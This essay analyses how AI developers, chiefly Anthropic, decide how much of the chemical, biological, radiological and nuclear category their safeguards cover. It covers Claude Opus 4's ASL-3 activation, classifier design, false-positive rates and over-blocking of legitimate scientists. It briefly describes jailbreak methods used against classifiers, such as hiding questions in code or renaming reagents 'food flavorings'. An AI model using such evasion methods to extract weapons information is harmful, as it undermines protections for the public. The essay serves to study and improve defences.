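# When a biology threshold triggers AI safeguards: how much of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category they should cover

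## How a capability threshold leads to safeguards

The companies that develop the most capable AI models test how much those models could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Several of these companies group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into a single risk category (CBRN), as armed forces and emergency services did long before them. When the tests give cause for concern, the developer adds safeguards that refuse, block or monitor certain requests. If only the biology results are worrying, the developer has to decide whether the safeguards should cover biology alone or all four areas. The decision also affects chemists, nuclear engineers, clinicians and biologists, who have ordinary reasons to ask about the same subjects and may have their requests refused, blocked or monitored.

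### The four domains

Chemical weapons injure or kill by poisoning. Familiar examples are sarin, a nerve agent, and sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. Synthetic chemists, pesticide manufacturers, toxicologists and emergency physicians work with related compounds or their effects.

Biological weapons use pathogens, such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins that living things produce. Some pathogens pass from person to person, so a small release could start an epidemic. Microbiologists, vaccine developers, hospital laboratories and public-health agencies handle many of the same organisms every day.

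A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A "dirty bomb", for example, combines a conventional explosive with a radioactive source. Hospitals use such sources to treat cancer and industry uses them to inspect welds, so medical physicists, radiographers and radiation-safety officers know the material well.

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. They need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few besides states can make. Reactor engineers, nuclear physicists, fuel specialists and arms-control inspectors rely on much of the same science that weapons do.

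The domains overlap slightly. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, has a biological origin but acts like a chemical poison, and the chemical and biological weapons treaties both cover it. Anyone who builds a safeguard for biology only has to decide whether it should cover ricin.

### The threshold and what sets it off

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a capability threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards are no longer enough. If a model reaches that level, the company must apply a stricter standard. To keep the existing safeguards, the company has to show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold, using tests on versions without safety training. If it cannot show this, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so uncertainty alone can trigger the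 stricter safeguards.

A model reaches the weapons threshold, CBRN-3, when it can significantly help people with basic STEM backgrounds (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other tools already give. Anthropic measures it against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise at the start. The policy also has a shorter wording, in which the model helps people "create/obtain and deploy" the weapons. Under the fuller wording, a model that helped significantly with production alone would qualify, whereas the shorter one seems to require help with deployment too. Crossing CBRN-3 calls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which consists of a deployment standard to guard against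 misuse by users and a security standard to guard against theft of the model.

Help with weapons in one domain appears to be enough to cross the threshold. This is an inference, because neither wording puts an "or" between the four domains, and the "or" in the fuller wording joins obtaining, producing and deploying. But it is hard to avoid: a biological weapon is a CBRN weapon, so a model that gave a novice significant help with one would meet the definition even if it were no use on plutonium. The next threshold up, CBRN-4, concerns help to state weapons programs, and Anthropic defines it concretely only for biology: the model would lift a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the other domains count in CBRN-3, because the company treats its list of specific capabilities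 of concern as sensitive.

### Evidence, category and safeguard

The phrase "triggered CBRN safeguards" combines three things that can differ in scope. The evidence may come from virology tests alone, which makes biology the triggering domain. The category is whatever the policy names, here all four domains. The safeguard scope is the set of topics and tasks on which a given safeguard acts. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a standard named for CBRN, but its first classifiers acted on biology alone. Another developer could respond to the same kind of evidence with a single filter that also covers nerve agents and reactor physics.

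The policy text does not settle which of these is right. The ASL-3 deployment standard requires robustness against persistent attempts to misuse "the capability in question", which could mean the whole category or only the ability that the tests uncovered. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic chose a reading that permits a narrow scope. The company would identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help someone develop or acquire a CBRN weapon, and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that protection was lower against other approaches to CBRN weapons.

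The category of weapons covered can also change. When Anthropic introduced the third version of the policy, it described the ASL-3 deployment standard as "primarily about" risks from chemical and biological weapons. The research institute GovAI reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for those weapons.

### The kinds of safeguard

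Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous CBRN-related requests under ASL-2, the baseline standard before ASL-3. A developer can aim this training at one domain by choosing the examples, but the resulting boundary lies inside the model, where nobody can read it directly. Users can get around refusal training with prompts called jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of jailbreak attempts that sought chemical-weapons information from a Claude model. The system blocked 14% of them with refusal training alone and 95% with classifiers added.

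A classifier here is a separate AI system that reads a model's inputs and outputs and can stop a reply partway through. Its rules determine how much it covers.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes offline monitors that review conversations later. Because they do not have to keep pace with a live conversation, they can use more computing power and perform better, but they cannot intervene right away. They also let the company estimate how often its real-time classifiers miss harmful content or flag harmless content. A developer can use a monitor for one domain or all four. Wider coverage reduces users' privacy somewhat, but the monitor itself does not block any answers.

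When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model may answer it, which gives the user something better than a refusal. This is called fallback, and it has the same scope as the classifier that triggers it. The 2025 policy already listed "downgrading to a less-capable model in a particular domain" among the interim measures the company might take. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a working example, in which Claude Opus 5 takes over biology requests that the classifiers flag in Claude Fable 5, a stronger model.

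Trusted access relaxes the safeguards for users the developer has vetted. Anthropic checks that an organization is legitimate, has basic security measures and has complied with Anthropic's usage policy in the past. It then exempts the organization from "certain classifier actions" while monitoring continues. An exemption can only be as specific as the classifiers allow. If one classifier covers four domains and can only be turned on or off as a whole, a vetted virologist gains access to nerve-agent chemistry along with virology.

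Protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold everything it has learned, differs from these other safeguards because it can't be limited to one domain. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model's knowledge of all four domains and can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitors or exemptions. Refusal training stays in the weights, but Anthropic notes that further training can probably remove it easily. Anthropic reports more than 100 ASL-3 security controls, including sign-off by a second person before anyone gets access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems. A threshold crossed on biology alone brings this protection to all four domains without restricting chemists' use of the model. Disagreement about scope concerns the other safeguards, which determine which questions the model answers.

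### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a document it calls a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that sorts uses of the model. The deployed version sorted them into prohibited uses, borderline uses that could be permissible but relate to the threat, and clearly permissible uses. The research version had only a harmful and a harmless list. Its chemical-weapons example lists acquiring, purifying and scaling up restricted chemicals as harmful, and common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry as harmless.

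To turn such rules into a classifier, Sharma and colleagues have a language model without safety training write requests that span the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. They create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques, and they have a model invent new attacks. They add a large pool of harmless conversations so that the classifier also learns what ordinary use looks like. Finally, they train two language models on the labeled examples, one to judge prompts and one to judge replies.

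After each token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply, the reply classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given the text so far. If the estimate passes a fixed cutoff, the system stops the reply. A lower cutoff catches more harmful text but also interrupts more harmless text. The researchers chose the cutoffs that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals of harmless requests under set limits. For instance, the refusal rate could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

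Attackers found ways around the pair of classifiers. They scattered a question through a block of computer code, or had the model call reagents "food flavorings", so that neither prompt nor reply looked harmful alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to read each reply together with its prompt (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). To reduce computation, they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage.

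The same method can train classifiers to cover all of CBRN or only part of it. Anthropic's researchers have trained classifiers on rules for all of CBRN and on rules for chemical weapons alone, and the first deployed set covered biology. The company changes the scope by rewriting the rules, generating new training data and retraining the classifiers.

### False positives, false negatives and over-blocking

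A false positive is a request outside the intended scope that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a request inside the scope that it misses. The table applies the rates that Sharma and colleagues measured for their chemical-weapons classifiers to an invented mix of requests.

| Invented traffic | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 harmless requests | 380 (false positives) | 99,620 |
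| 100 jailbreak attempts | 95 | 5 (false negatives) |

The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless request in 250, but harmless requests are so much more common than attacks that they make up four in five of the blocked requests. The figure of 380 rests on a modest sample. The researchers found about 19 more refusals in 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and the table counts all of them as mistakes.

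The share of traffic refused or flagged has fallen a long way, from about 44% for an early prototype tuned for robustness above all to 0.05% for the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic in 2026. The breadth of the rules seems to matter too. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to a constitution for the whole of CBRN, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the increase they measured with the chemical-weapons rules. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the two sets of rules may differ in more than breadth and the paper does not set out to compare them.

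An average false-positive rate over all traffic also hides differences between users. Most people never ask about pathogens or reagents, and those who do can face a far higher rate. Sharma and colleagues found the rise in false positives "more noticeable" on chemistry questions. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 17.9% on the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After the company retrained the classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-positive rate on the GPQA biology questions rose to 21.5%. Anthropic suspected that the classifier had begun to block more general biology. Exam questions differ from a biologist's everyday work, but the gap between about one question in five and a fraction of a percent of all traffic is large enough to matter.

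Over-blocking means any loss of legitimate use, whether from false positives or from a scope that deliberately includes legitimate work. In August 2026 Anthropic still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable 5 to a weaker model because it considered them dual-use (usable for both beneficial and harmful ends). A drug developer whose question is diverted loses legitimate use of Fable 5, but the case doesn't count as a false positive because the classifier worked as intended. An AI developer could even lower its false-positive rate by widening the written scope, since some blocks previously counted as errors would then count as correct.

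## Claude Opus 4 in May 2025: a CBRN standard with biology-only classifiers

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, and so did Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but its policy treats the two situations alike.

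### A precaution, planned in advance

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes how the company reached this position. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested the models, and a second internal team reviewed and criticized the findings. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which standard each model needed. The testers used snapshots, copies of a model saved at various points in training, some of which lacked the usual training against harmful answers. One snapshot might do best in biology and another in computer security, so the testers reported the scores from all of them. This makes the assessment cautious, because the released model may not have had every ability found in the snapshots.

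Most of the tests were what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. If a model does badly on one, the company can be confident that it lacks the dangerous ability. A good result is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because answering questions or writing a plan is easier than making a weapon. To show that a model has crossed a threshold, the company needs a rule-in evaluation, which sets a higher bar and typically involves a trial with human participants. Anthropic ruled out the ASL-4 threshold for both models and the ASL-3 threshold for Sonnet 4. It could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, so it released that model with ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary, provisional action".

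Anthropic planned to strengthen the safeguards before it had these results. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had shown some improvement on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's activation report, the company decided after launching that model to give its next top model stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start finding their faults. It also kept open the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. The word "trigger" therefore slightly overstates the role of the biology results, which removed any case for delaying safeguards that Anthropic already meant to introduce with this model.

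Even so, the concern behind the plan was biological. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a COVID-like virus and an unusually dangerous influenza strain as examples of what an attacker might try to make with a model's help. He added that, judging by the company's modeling, this might be possible.

### The biology tests

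The test closest to the threshold's wording measured how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic hired outside participants and gave them up to two days to draft a complete plan. Each group had eight to ten people. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

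The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing each model group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, the company had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and the start of significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3.

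The small groups partly explain this caution. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 percentage points for both the control and Opus 4 scores. If the Opus 4 average stays at 63% and the control average varies within its margin, from 12% to 38%, the uplift ranges from about 5.3 to 1.7 times. That range includes both of the company's limits. A trial of this size could raise or lower concern, but it could not reliably show whether the model's uplift was above or below 2.8 times.

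Every participant's plan, including those made with Opus 4, also had at least one critical failure, a mistake serious enough to undermine the plan. Anthropic's post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) adds that the groups with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer such failures than the control group. It also describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which weakens the common argument that novices would fail in the laboratory for lack of hands-on skill.

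A pair of long virology tasks produced the most worrying scores. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science to test whether a model working by itself with software tools could complete the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. Each task included biological design and laboratory protocols, and the model had to get every subtask right to succeed. A score below 0.50 would rule out the ASL-3 ability, a score above 0.80 would rule it in, and anything between would call for more evidence.

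| Test | Anthropic's bar | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift over internet only) | up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons-knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

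Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on the first task. But the measure is generous because it takes the best of five attempts, and the second task's measure also gives the model five tries. A novice who received five different answers might not know which to trust. Anthropic made this point about a creative biology test, where it treated the average as the more faithful figure because an attacker could not check which answers were right. The gains on the virology tasks also came mainly from designing genetic sequences, which is desk work, rather than from the laboratory protocols.

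Other results were less alarming. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons and compared the models' answers with those of novices, people with a relevant degree and experts with relevant doctorates. Anthropic's threshold was matching or beating the experts on 27 questions. Opus 4 did so on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considers the human grading unreliable. Another test asked whether a model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and escape DNA suppliers' screening. The models achieved one or the other but never both. On four sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, Opus 4 reached the human level on three and fell well short on the fourth, which involved interpreting figures.

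The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, had become too easy to be informative. It asks about problems in virology experiments, often with images, and expert virologists average 22.1%. Opus 4 scored higher than that, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but kept making critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Sonnet 4 showed some improvement, but not enough to increase harm. Across all the tests, Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at several parts of the work but unreliable at the whole task. These results support Anthropic's claim that it could not rule the ability out, but they fall far short of showing that Opus 4 had it.

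### What Anthropic tested for the other three domains

The system card presents these results under the heading "CBRN evaluations", but every test it lists there concerns biology. Two short passages cover the other domains. Anthropic ran no specific evaluations for chemical weapons, "in favor of prioritizing biological risks". It drew on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, two government bodies that test advanced models. The passage on chemical weapons mentions "some mitigations for chemical risks" without saying what they are, and it includes no results from either institute.

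Anthropic ran no internal evaluations for radiological or nuclear weapons either. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, tests the models for these risks under a formal partnership that began in February 2024. Anthropic does not publish the results. It knows little of the detail itself because the NNSA, to protect sensitive nuclear information, shares only high-level metrics and guidance. Both government institutes also tested Opus 4 before its release, with a remit covering all of CBRN.

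Outside experts tested the model for nuclear and radiological risks, at least, and they had access to knowledge that a private company lacks. But there is no public finding, so readers of the system card cannot tell whether Opus 4 could give a novice significant help with a nerve agent or a radioactive source, or how far it was from doing so. The policy did not require Anthropic to settle this before release. Since biology alone was enough to call for ASL-3, a further finding on chemistry would not have changed which standard applied, though it could have changed what the classifiers covered.

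### How outsiders judged the evidence

Soon after the release, the research institute Epoch AI examined eight AI developers' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It concluded that such tests do not give strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests show that the danger is plausible and give no grounds for dismissing it. Epoch AI also identified Opus 4's biological capabilities as the main trigger for the activation.

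Part of the criticism is that Anthropic published neither the rubric for the planning trial nor an explanation of where the trial's limits came from. Epoch AI points out that with a control score of 25%, a fivefold uplift would mean a score of 125%. The system card does not make clear whether the scale runs past 100%, and if it does not, no group could have reached that limit. Disclosing the scale's range would not help an attacker, though withholding the dangerous details may be sensible. For many of the tests, Epoch AI could do little more than rely on Anthropic's account.

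The second criticism is about the physical work of making a weapon. People who doubt that chatbots add much to the risk stress that this work requires manual skill gained through practice and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. Tests that use written plans and multiple-choice questions barely measure either obstacle. Epoch AI thinks the objection about manual skill may be overstated, since virologists do not rank such skill far above other obstacles, and it notes that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Settling the matter would take larger laboratory trials, and Anthropic was co-sponsoring one in 2025.

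Epoch AI also credits Anthropic with describing ten biology evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's document for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI could find nothing published on the subject by four of the eight developers. Developers may have an incentive to test or report too little, because worrying results lead to more work and more friction for users. Anthropic's decision went against that incentive, which is some reason to believe the company took its results seriously.

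In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4 while its current policy still did not publicly define that level. The objection is a fair test of whether the company keeps its promises, but it has no bearing on which domains ASL-3 should cover.

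None of this outside criticism supplies the missing chemical, radiological and nuclear evidence. Epoch AI set out to assess biology tests, and its qualified support for the decision is for caution about biology.

### "CBRN" in the text, biology in the footnotes

Anthropic's launch announcement described the new safeguards in terms of the whole CBRN category. Anthropic wrote that the deployment measures were narrowly focused on "CBRN-weapons related tasks of concern", and that classifiers trained on examples of "harmful and harmless CBRN-related prompts and completions" would block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". A chemist reading this would reasonably conclude that the new classifiers screened questions about nerve agents.

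Anthropic said in footnote 6 of the activation report that the classifiers were initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was considering an expansion to "some other CBRN threats". The word "some" suggests that even an expanded system might not have covered all four domains.

The announcement also had a footnote on this, attached to the phrase about tasks of concern. According to a third-party transcription of the page, the footnote repeats that the first classifiers dealt only with biological weapons, because Anthropic believed that these "account for the vast majority of the risk". So the company disclosed the limit in both documents, but only in the notes. The main text is not false, but it is easy to misread, and the wording in other documents varies. The system card describes "a particular focus on biological risk mitigation", which is weaker than "exclusively".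 The September post again describes the measures as covering tasks related to CBRN weapons in general, and calls biological weapons "a major initial focus".

That post also gives the fullest account of why biology came first. Anthropic's first reason is that an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its initial target, whereas other weapons have more local effects. Its second is that missing knowledge matters more than it did, because some of the material obstacles to biological work have shrunk. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper, reagent kits have become standardized and basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy.

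These are sensible reasons to begin with biology, but they concern the weapons and the world and have little to do with what Opus 4 could do. The claim that biology makes up the vast majority of the risk compares four domains, and Anthropic published test results for only one. An expert might well accept the claim for the first reason alone, because an epidemic can kill more people than a release of sarin. That judgment about consequences justifies putting biology first, but it does not show that the added risk in chemistry was small enough to leave to the older safeguards.

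Anthropic's discussion of sarin, a chemical weapon, makes the boundary less clear. Both documents give its chemical formula as an example of a single, widely available fact that the ASL-3 measures are not meant to withhold. The announcement concedes that the measures "may incidentally prevent" such an answer, and the activation report says that they "often do". Anthropic does not say whether the biology classifiers or the model's refusal training was responsible. If it was the classifiers, they were already producing false positives in chemistry, but if it was the training, the example has little to do with the new measures.

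### What still covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The ASL-2 protections remained in force for all four domains. Opus 4 was still trained to refuse dangerous CBRN requests, and Anthropic's usage policy still prohibited them. The company monitored its platforms for misuse and filtered the data customers used to train their own versions of its models. Its agreement with the NNSA also allowed the two to develop safety measures together, and that work led to a separate nuclear classifier.

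Some of the new ASL-3 measures also covered more than the classifiers did. Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that worked across CBRN topics, according to Anthropic's safeguards report, and the company paid $1,500 to $26,000 to people who reported such jailbreaks in its real-time defenses. The security controls on the model's weights protected everything the model knew. But none of these measures could stop a reply about a chemical weapon as the model wrote it, which left that task to refusal training.

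Anthropic acknowledges in the safeguards report that widely known jailbreaks can defeat the refusals of most AI models that lack classifiers. For Opus 4 with its classifiers, it expected a comparable jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This rough estimate applies to the biological uses the classifiers were built to block. For requests about nerve agents, Opus 4 remained largely as vulnerable to jailbreaks as models without classifiers.

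The system card reports one measurement of how well Opus 4 resisted jailbreaks without the new classifiers. In a standard test, Anthropic found that at least one attack succeeded for 18.21% of the harmful prompts in the model's ordinary mode, and for 2.24% when the model reasoned at length before answering. The prompts did not focus on weapons of mass destruction, and a determined attacker could try methods that the test left out, so these figures cannot be taken as success rates for chemistry prompts. But they suggest that protection outside biology depended a good deal on how someone used the model.

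Anthropic acknowledged the difference in its safeguards report, where it said that its level of protection was lower against "approaches to CBRN weapons different from the ones we've focused on" and against threats that need only a little guidance from a model. The company considered both less likely than the threats it had prioritized, but said it was uncertain about their relative likelihood. Because it withheld the details of its threat models, outsiders cannot tell which biological approaches also fell outside its focus.

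In its activation report, Anthropic concluded that it met a standard for CBRN weapons and declared itself robust to persistent attempts to misuse the model's "CBRN-related capabilities". Its argument in the safeguards report assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and wants a weapon "in line with what we've built our classifier guards around". The second assumption excludes attackers interested in chemistry from the main analysis. Anthropic says that consultations with experts make it highly likely that these assumptions capture most of the risk. The experts it names are Deloitte and SecureBio, which it describes elsewhere as having experience in biosecurity, although a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, included a broader group. The conclusion about CBRN therefore depends on the prior judgment that most of the risk comes from biology.

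The company also saw an advantage in a narrow scope because it expected fewer people to look for ways around classifiers that interfered with few users.

### How much of biology the classifiers blocked

Before the release, Anthropic tested whether the classifiers covered a wide enough range of harmful biology. It ran them on questions from three sources and counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the model's answer.

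| Source of the questions | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions | 64.6% |
| VCT, on problems in virology experiments | 72.3% |
| An internal trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |

Anthropic did not expect to reach 100% on either of the first two sets, so those figures may not reflect failures of coverage. Both sets were designed to avoid publishing information that could help an attacker. WMDP consists of stand-in questions that relate to dangerous knowledge without containing the most dangerous parts of it, and VCT excludes some clearly hazardous material. Neither set includes the questions that bear directly on Anthropic's threat model. The internal trial does, and the classifiers missed nothing in it. That result is more relevant, but outsiders cannot check it, and a company would expect its classifiers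 to do well on the uses it built them to block.

The VCT's questions are about experiments that go wrong, which a virologist might ask a colleague or a chatbot about. The test already excluded some of the plainly hazardous material, and the classifiers blocked 72.3% of the questions that remained. That rate is reassuring as an estimate of how many attacks the safeguards would catch, but it also suggests that virologists with legitimate questions could lose a lot of help. Few users ask questions this specialized, so the test cannot show how often this happened in practice. But it does show that a scope limited to biological weapons could still cover a large part of legitimate virology.

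The classifiers also performed well against known attacks. In an automated test with 25 harmful biology questions and about 10,000 altered versions of them, they blocked 99.7%. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had succeeded in an earlier round of testing, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts. Anthropic's largest body of evidence from human attackers is less direct, because it comes from a prototype safeguard against chemical weapons rather than the biology classifiers Anthropic deployed.

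A separate trial tested how much a working jailbreak would help an attacker. Anthropic divided people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a protected model and a tool that applied a working jailbreak for them. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though technical problems gave them an extra day. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would help as little. Still, the result suggests that a classifier can make a model less useful to a novice attacker even when some answers get through.

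Anthropic reports that the new safeguards stopped every harmful reply to the biology prompts in its general test of harmful requests. The published evidence on how the safeguards affected legitimate users is weaker. The system card reports that Opus 4 refused only 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but its examples are about matters such as storing ammunition at home. It also gives no separate result for Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on, although it does for harmful requests. The low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of what a biologist would have experienced.

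The false-positive rates on GPQA biology questions, 17.9% before retraining and 21.5% after, come from an experiment on repairing the classifiers quickly. The researchers split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack tests by date, retrained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce the extra false positives by adding more harmless examples from advanced biology.

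Neither percentage was measured on user traffic, so the 21.5% figure does not mean that Opus 4 turned away a fifth of biologists' requests. Anthropic expected false positives in live use to affect only "a narrow range of traffic", and said it had reduced them significantly since the research stage. Neither of its two reports on the activation gives a false-positive rate for the classifiers Anthropic deployed that May, for biologists or for users in general.

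## Chemistry: how developers joined it to biology

The first classifiers that Anthropic deployed targeted biology alone, although the company had used chemical weapons as a test subject while developing the method. Its plans from October 2024, recorded in its published policy history (Anthropic, 2026), had described classifiers, monitors and access controls against severe misuse of CBRN technologies in general. Anthropic added chemistry some months after the first deployment. In February 2026 it included chemistry with biology in its new weapons thresholds, which leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had already paired the two domains, while Google DeepMind and the European Union kept all four together.

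### The chemical-weapons classifiers and their cost

Sharma and colleagues describe two systems that are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype that outside attackers tried to break, with rules covering all of CBRN. About 183 active participants, offered rewards of up to $15,000, looked for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten weapons questions. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product.

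For the other system, the researchers wrote new rules about chemical weapons alone, to show that they could apply the method to a different subject. They tested the system with automated attacks. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected Claude model, and that challenge also focused on chemical weapons.

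Two extra models read every conversation, whatever its subject, so the added computation is spread across the whole service, while the refusals fall more heavily on people who ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues had already reduced both the computation and the refusals compared with the prototype. They built the new classifiers from a smaller model and greatly expanded the list of harmless uses in the rules. They had found that a list of permitted subjects was essential for keeping refusals down, so a chemist's access also depends on which uses the rules permit.

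These figures are now out of date. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and compared it with three newer ones. In their tests, attackers again tried to get answers about CBRN weapons.

| Design | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
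| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe as the first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last design is a simple calculation on numbers that the protected model already produces as it writes. It takes almost no extra compute, and it passed only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the compute used by the older classifiers, not by the model. If the older classifiers added roughly 23.7% to the model's compute, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones would add a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate because the rebuilt system was not identical to the original.

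The low refusal rates are partly a choice, because the researchers set the cutoffs for the first three designs so that the classifiers would flag about 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The improvement was in how much protection they could get at that rate. Still, the comparison weakens the worry that broader rules lead to many more refusals. With rules for all of CBRN, the rebuilt older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, far less than the 0.38 percentage points that the chemistry-only rules had added a year before. Better training and different cutoffs seem to have mattered more than the number of domains.

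It is still unclear how these safeguards would affect chemists. Cunningham and colleagues tested the last design in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of which presumably had nothing to do with chemistry. They found that the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. The second stage should correct some of those mistakes.

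### When the deployed filters began to cover chemistry

The classifiers of May 2025 covered only biology. The first sign of a wider scope came with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, Anthropic's help page for users whose messages the filters had blocked, explains that the filters are meant to prevent help with tasks related to CBRN weapons. A companion page for software developers, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, describes the blocked content as a "narrow category".

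The label alone is weak evidence, since Anthropic had already applied it to the biology-only classifiers. Better evidence is that Anthropic advises users to be careful with biology and suggests that anyone whose application does not need "biological or chemical information" rephrase requests to avoid it. The company would have little reason to mention chemistry if chemical content never triggered the filters, and it gives no such advice about reactors or radioactive sources. But the advice would also make sense if biology filters were catching some chemistry by accident, as may have happened with sarin's formula on Opus 4.

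Anthropic is more cautious in its system cards than in its help pages. The contents list of its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows a short passage on chemical risks, but every CBRN test named there is about biology. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it monitors for chemical risks but does not mention blocking. The first clear statement about blocking is in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Anthropic writes that it maintains "blocking classifiers for high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content" alongside its monitoring.

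That sentence begins "As we have in the past", which could refer to the monitoring, the blocking or both. So chemical blocking began sometime between May 2025 and April 2026. Autumn 2025 is most likely, based on the help pages, but the public record does not establish the date. A chemist who used Claude during those months could not have known whether a refusal came from a chemistry classifier, a mistake by a biology classifier or the model's own training.

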